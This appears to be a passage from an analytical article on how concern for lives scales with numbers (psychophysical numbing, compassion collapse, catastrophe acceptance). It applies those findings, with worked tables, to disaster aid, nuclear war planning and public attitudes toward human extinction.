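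As more credits came under threat, activity rose in visual areas and in part of the prefrontal cortex. As more lives at home came under threat, activity fell in many regions, including one near the right temple that is associated with taking another person's perspective, and rose in none. This decline came from the main planned analysis. For lives abroad, activity followed an inverted U in several regions, where responses were weaker to one person and to more than 500 people than to the numbers in between. The researchers tested for that shape only after seeing signs of it in the data, although earlier theories had proposed it. They conclude that the responses to lives at home are consistent with a collapse of compassion and do not reflect psychophysical numbing.

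Other results from the same participants complicate that conclusion. When participants saw the outcome, three brain regions linked to feeling other people's pain responded, or tended to respond, more to deaths than to survivals. This difference grew with the number of victims, both at home and abroad. After the scan, participants also rated headlines about larger numbers as more emotionally negative. The decline therefore occurred only when people read that others were in danger. It may have occurred because a crowd is harder to imagine than one person, rather than because people care less about the crowd.

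Outside the scanner, the same 25 people played the role of a government minister deciding how much to spend on projects that would save people from floods. Each project had its own budget of up to £100,000. Spending rose by about £13,800 for each tenfold increase in the number of lives, which Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler describe as logarithmic scaling. The totals in the table are their reported average spending per life for the British projects, multiplied by the number of lives. The table also shows how close the two middle totals are to a logarithmic curve and a power curve, each drawn through the smallest and largest totals.

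| Lives saved | Average per life | Total | Logarithm | Power law, exponent 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £13,175 | £13,000 | £13,000 | £13,000 |
| 5 | £2,972 | £15,000 | £24,000 | £18,000 |
| 32 | £721 | £23,000 | £37,000 | £25,000 |
| 10,812 | £7.04 | £76,000 | £76,000 | £76,000 |

The power curve fits better, as it did for the medical grants, but its exponent is well below the 0.32 found for wars. If concern for lives worked like the perception of brightness, we would expect similar exponents in both tasks.

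The £100,000 budget limit distorts the results for the largest projects. Participants could spend the full amount to save one life, but no more than £9.25 a life to save 10,812 people. A minister who valued every life at £13,175 would have needed £142 million for the largest project. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler reply that the amount per life was already falling steeply at small numbers, where only two or three of the 25 participants spent the maximum. The reply is convincing for five lives, which would have required only about £66,000 at £13,175 each. At 32 lives an equal valuation would have exceeded the limit, but participants gave £721 a life when they could have given £3,125. Even so, the limit may have influenced the small projects indirectly, because a participant who treated the range from £0 to £100,000 as a rating scale would have kept the high amounts for the larger numbers.

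Slovic holds that people value what they feel. In this study, as the number of lives at home rose, spending rose but the brain's response to their danger fell, so that response alone cannot have determined how much people spent. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler suggest that other processes partly compensate for the decline when people decide on a budget. Arithmetic is an obvious candidate, since the participants saw several projects of very different sizes and could compare them. The researchers advise caution about the spending results until larger samples replicate them.

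### Judgement by prototype

Kahneman explains the oil-pond study by what he calls judgement by prototype, without assuming a curve for how people perceive number. People represent a group by a typical member and value the group by the feeling that this member evokes. The picture of an oil-soaked bird is the same however many birds are dying, so the theory predicts the same response for any number of birds, which is close to what the study found.

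A study by Hsee and Rottenstreich supports the idea that images contribute to scope insensitivity. Participants who saw photographs of pandas offered about as much to save one panda as to save four, while those who saw dots representing the pandas offered more for four. A single curve relating number to feeling would predict the same pattern in both cases, since the numbers were the same.

Flat responses are less common when people see several numbers. The students who set minimums for medical grants and the participants who funded flood projects adjusted their answers to the scale of the problem. Kahneman can explain this by adding that deliberate thought sometimes corrects a first impression, particularly when a comparison draws attention to the number. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because it can then explain a flat response as intuition and a rising one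 as correction. The fairest test gives each person one number and nothing to compare it with. Fechner's law predicts that the average answer will still rise with the number, while judgement by prototype predicts no change.

Prototypes do not explain a true collapse, in which people offer less for eight children than for one, because the image stays the same. They are more consistent with the failed replications, in which a single victim had no advantage.

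### Deaths and survivors in disaster donations

Evangelidis and Van den Bergh (2013), in *The Number of Fatalities Drives Disaster Aid*, found that donations after natural disasters rise with the number of people killed but not with the number of survivors affected, although only the survivors can benefit from the money. According to The Nation's Health, they examined 381 disasters between January 2000 and July 2011. Each additional death was associated with more than $9,000 in additional donations.

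A general insensitivity to large numbers cannot explain this, because donors responded to one large number, the deaths, and ignored another, the people affected. Slovic could answer that death arouses feeling and "affected" does not, but then the difference comes from the meaning of the number and not from the curve. The $9,000 figure is also an average over all the disasters, so it does not show whether the hundredth death brought in less money than the tenth.

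Evangelidis's simpler explanation is that people find deaths easier to judge. They can be fairly sure that a disaster with 1,500 deaths is worse than one with 1,000, but "affected" might mean anything from losing a home to losing power for a day. This fits decision by sampling well. News reports give people a stock of death tolls to rank a new one against, but few people remember how many survivors an earthquake affected.

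The other two theories fit the donations less well. Judgement by prototype explains why donors ignored the number of survivors, but it predicts that they would also ignore the number of deaths, unless deadlier disasters also produced more distressing images. Compassion collapse predicts that giving will eventually fall as deaths mount, but on average it rose. Västfjäll and colleagues respond that sudden disasters, unlike chronic hunger and disease, attract vivid coverage with personal stories of identified victims. Deadlier disasters also usually receive more coverage, which could explain part of the link between deaths and donations.

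## Using the law to explain weak concern about human extinction

Human extinction would kill about eight billion people, yet societies devote comparatively little to preventing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposes one reason in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). He argues that the brain cannot produce a feeling a thousand times as strong as the grief of one funeral, so when a risk grows from 10 million deaths to 100 million, people do not become ten times as determined to prevent it. If feeling grows with the logarithm of the number of deaths, starting from zero at one death, the larger toll feels only 14 percent worse. If it follows a power law with an exponent of 0.32, as in the ratings of wars, the larger toll feels about twice as bad.

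Yudkowsky takes the curve from the 1997 experiments on refugee camps and medical grants, which he reads as evidence that the valuation of lives obeys Weber's law, "meaning that we use a logarithmic scale". This claims more than the experiments show. Weber's law concerns which differences people can detect, and only a tenth of the students who set minimums for the grants gave answers consistent with a logarithmic response. His 2007 blog post *Scope Insensitivity* also reports "far higher support" for saving 4,500 refugees in the small camp than in the large one, but the average ratings differed by less than one point, and the replications reversed the difference. The post doesn't mention extinction. Both texts also cite Baron and Greene's finding that a tenfold change in the number of lives saved had no effect on people's answers, which no rising curve predicts.

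The curve is only one of Yudkowsky's explanations. He also suggests that people stay calm about extinction because everyone around them looks calm, and that the subject triggers "a different mode of thinking", in which people who would never hurt a child wonder aloud whether humanity deserves to survive. He offers this last idea as a personal observation. If it is right, people respond to extinction in a different way than to smaller disasters, and a curve fitted to those disasters would not apply to it.

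### Eight billion deaths on the curve

Eight billion deaths are 8,000 times as many as one million. They feel 1.65 times as bad on the logarithmic curve, and about 18 times as bad on a power curve with an exponent of 0.32 (8,000^0.32 ≈ 17.7).

The curve is flattest near extinction. If a catastrophe has already killed 99 percent of humanity, then with an exponent of 0.32, the deaths of the remaining 80 million people account for 1 − 0.99^0.32, or about 0.3 percent, of how bad extinction feels. If the same 80 million people were the only ones to die in a disaster, their deaths would feel 23 percent as bad as extinction, which is about 70 times as much.

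Slovic contrasts such curves with two models of how people should value lives. In the first, every life has equal value, so the deaths of the last 1 percent of humanity add 1 percent to the total loss. In the second, deaths matter more as they begin to threaten the survival of a whole group, so the last 1 percent adds more than that. Slovic had genocide in mind, but the second model applies equally to a species. The compressed curve gives the least weight to the last survivors, who matter most under the second model. The size of this mistake depends on which model is right. Someone who thinks extinction is bad only for the people it kills has no reason to adopt the second model.

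### Planned deaths in a nuclear war

After his work on genocide, Slovic applied the curve to nuclear weapons. *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (Slovic and Lin, 2020) starts from the laws of war, which forbid attacks that would kill an "excessive" number of civilians compared with the military advantage. Planners must judge what is excessive. If their concern levels off as the toll rises, they may accept millions of deaths and sincerely believe that the attack is lawful.

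As evidence, Slovic and Lin cite the military analyst Daniel Ellsberg on American plans for war with the Soviet bloc. The expected death toll rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961. The later toll is at least 13 times as large, but it would feel only 2.3 times as bad with an exponent of 0.32, and 16 percent worse on the logarithmic curve.

Ellsberg himself attributes the rise to the air force replacing its atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs and aiming them at essentially the same, steadily growing list of targets. Nobody made a new judgement that the extra deaths were necessary. The curve describes how people weigh a death toll, so it explains little if nobody weighed this one. Slovic could reply that numbness is the reason nobody thought a new judgement was needed, but institutional habit would have had the same result. Slovic and Lin also discuss dehumanisation,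 which lowers the value people place on enemy lives however many there are.

The survey experiments in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) test the curve more directly. In them, 2,957 Americans read about a ground war against Iran that the United States was expected to win, and chose between continuing it and launching a nuclear strike on a city. In one version the strike would reduce further American military deaths from 8,000 to zero, and in another from 20,000 to 12,000. Both strikes save 8,000 soldiers, but on a curve with an exponent of 0.32 the first is worth about five times as much. The first received more support, as predicted. However, only the first prevents all further American military deaths, and people may value reaching zero for its own sake. Comparing a cut from 20,000 to 12,000 with a cut from 9,000 to 1,000 would avoid this problem.

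Participants later considered two possible strikes side by side, one expected to kill 100,000 civilians and the other 2 million. Seeing the deadlier option made the smaller strike look like a lesser evil and increased support for using nuclear weapons. Participants would have had no reason to respond this way if they felt the same about both death tolls.

### Small chances of very large losses

A compressed curve also affects how people compare risks, and extinction is a risk. Consider 1,000 certain deaths and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths. The expected toll is 1,000 in both cases. If people multiply the feeling that each toll evokes by its probability, then with an exponent of 0.32 the certain deaths score 1,000^0.32 ≈ 9.1 and the gamble scores 1,000,000^0.32 / 1,000 ≈ 0.083. The certain deaths therefore seem about 110 times as bad as the gamble, or 500 times as bad on the logarithmic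 curve.

Surveys mostly find a preference in this direction. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviews studies that ask people to choose between social risks, most of them with equal expected tolls. A person who prefers the option with the more widely spread outcomes, such as a small chance of many deaths, is "catastrophe accepting". Of the 19 results in its table, 13 show catastrophe acceptance, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. In a survey about the London Underground, for example, 67 percent of 222 respondents thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, and 20 percent thought the opposite.

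Rheinberger and Treich treat numbing as one of several possible causes of catastrophe acceptance. Respondents in a study of road safety held planners responsible for repeated small accidents but excused a rare large one as chance. People also dislike choosing a plan that dooms particular individuals. The wording of the options affects choices too. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 78 percent preferred to gamble when the options described deaths, but 72 percent preferred the certain outcome when the same options described lives saved. A curve that flattens for both losses and gains explains this reversal. With such a curve, diminishing sensitivity produces catastrophe acceptance only when people think about deaths rather than rescues.

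The exceptions may be relevant to extinction. One of the three results showing catastrophe aversion comes from a study that included nuclear power accidents, which people dread and cannot control. Many extinction risks share those features, whereas road accidents do not. Most of the problems in the review put fewer than 1,000 lives at risk, far fewer than extinction would.

Rheinberger's own experiment on road deaths gave an exponent of 0.84, far above the 0.32 for wars. The table shows how much the choice of exponent matters, based on a new calculation. The last column compares 1,000 certain deaths with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths.

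| Curve | Badness of 8 billion deaths relative to 1 million | Share added by the last 1 percent of humanity | Badness of the certain deaths relative to the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 1.65 | 0.04% | 500 |
| Exponent 0.19 (flood spending) | 5.5 | 0.19% | 270 |
| Exponent 0.32 (wars) | 18 | 0.32% | 110 |
| Exponent 0.84 (road deaths) | 1,900 | 0.84% | 3 |
| Every life equal | 8,000 | 1% | 1 |

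With the exponent for road deaths, extinction would still feel far worse than any disaster in history, and numbing would explain little of the neglect. The experiments on rescues cannot show which row applies to billions of deaths, because the deadliest disease in the 1997 study killed 290,000 people and extinction would kill more than 27,000 times as many. The response might even stop rising, as decision by sampling implies, because people remember no death toll much larger than the 60 million of the Second World War.

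### Deaths and the lost future

Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, a loss that a curve relating concern to the number of deaths leaves out. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He disagreed, because survivors of the first war could rebuild and humanity might have a very long future.

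Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of this question to the public. They replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes and lowered the smaller death toll to 80 percent to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then judged which difference was greater. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80 and 100 percent dying.

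The study also included four variations on this control condition. One replaced humans with zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. In the third, participants were reminded to consider the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from extinction. In the fourth, they were told that humanity, if it survived, would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

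| Condition | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the future | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

All the increases over the control condition were statistically significant except those for sterilisation in the American sample and for the very good future among people devoted to reducing existential risk. Most people in the latter group already found extinction uniquely bad.

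The public's answers in the control condition fit both the numbing explanation and equal value per life, so they are no evidence of diminishing sensitivity. With an exponent of 0.32, the first 80 percent of deaths account for 93 percent of the badness of extinction. If every death counts equally, they account for 80 percent, which is still more than the remaining 20 percent. A person who felt every death in full, and considered nothing else, would therefore side with the majority.

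The variations are more informative because all of them compare 80 percent with 100 percent, so a curve for the number of victims predicts the same answer each time. Yet in both countries, the reminder doubled the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the future. The reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted, which would exaggerate its effect. The promise of a very good future does more than remind participants, since it gives them new facts about what extinction would destroy.

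One could try to save the numbing explanation by applying the curve to future people as well. Schubert and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that humanity's future could contain at least 10^16 lives. Suppose people feel the loss of those lives as they feel deaths, and humanity would recover fully from the smaller catastrophe. With an exponent of 0.32, the step from 80 percent to extinction would then feel about 95 times as large as the step from no catastrophe to 80 percent. So the power curve cannot explain the majority's answer unless people leave out most of the future. The logarithmic curve can explain it even if they count all those lives, because it gives the first step 22.6 units and the second only 14.3. But if people were already counting the future on a logarithmic scale, reminding them of it should not have changed their answers.

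### Concern and priority in later surveys

People express more than weak concern about extinction when a survey asks about it directly. In another of the 2019 studies, 78 percent of 183 Americans called it bad, and on average they rated the need to prevent it at 6.0 out of 7. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found similar attitudes in the United States and China, where between 66 and 70 percent of each sample said extinction within the next century would be bad. When Americans were given a list of reasons, those they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to future generations. People evidently recognise the lost future when someone mentions it.

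People show less concern about extinction when they compare it with other problems. In one American sample, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. People did not consider the risk negligible, since the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China. But the median chance they required to make it the top priority was higher, at 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China.

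Coleman and colleagues then tried to make the scale of extinction easier to grasp. Half of 1,000 Americans first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to become society's top priority. They then answered the same question about all of humanity. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5 percent, against 20 percent in the half who had not considered the city, so the comparison apparently made extinction seem more serious. Yet the two groups gave it almost the same priority over healthcare, education and other issues (0.64 and 0.54 on a scale from −3 to +3). If people's concern were weak mainly because they couldn't feel the size of the toll, the first group should have given extinction a clearly higher priority.

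Yudkowsky's 2007 post advises altruists to reason with the numbers instead of relying on the feeling that a single victim evokes. Coleman and colleagues spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching participants to multiply the probability of a disaster by its harm, and told them to use this method in their answers. The training left their priorities unchanged and lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 percent. A short lesson may not be enough to change such judgements, or people may consider present suffering more urgent for moral reasons that neither the Weber–Fechner law nor multiplying probability by harm accounts for.

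People may do little to prevent extinction even if they care strongly about it. Protection against extinction benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it, so people and countries have an incentive to leave the cost to others. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) adds an economic model in which the danger of extinction discourages prevention. People who expect that humanity may soon end have more reason to consume now and less reason to invest in the future. Having children can partly offset the prospect of their own deaths, but extinction would kill their children too.
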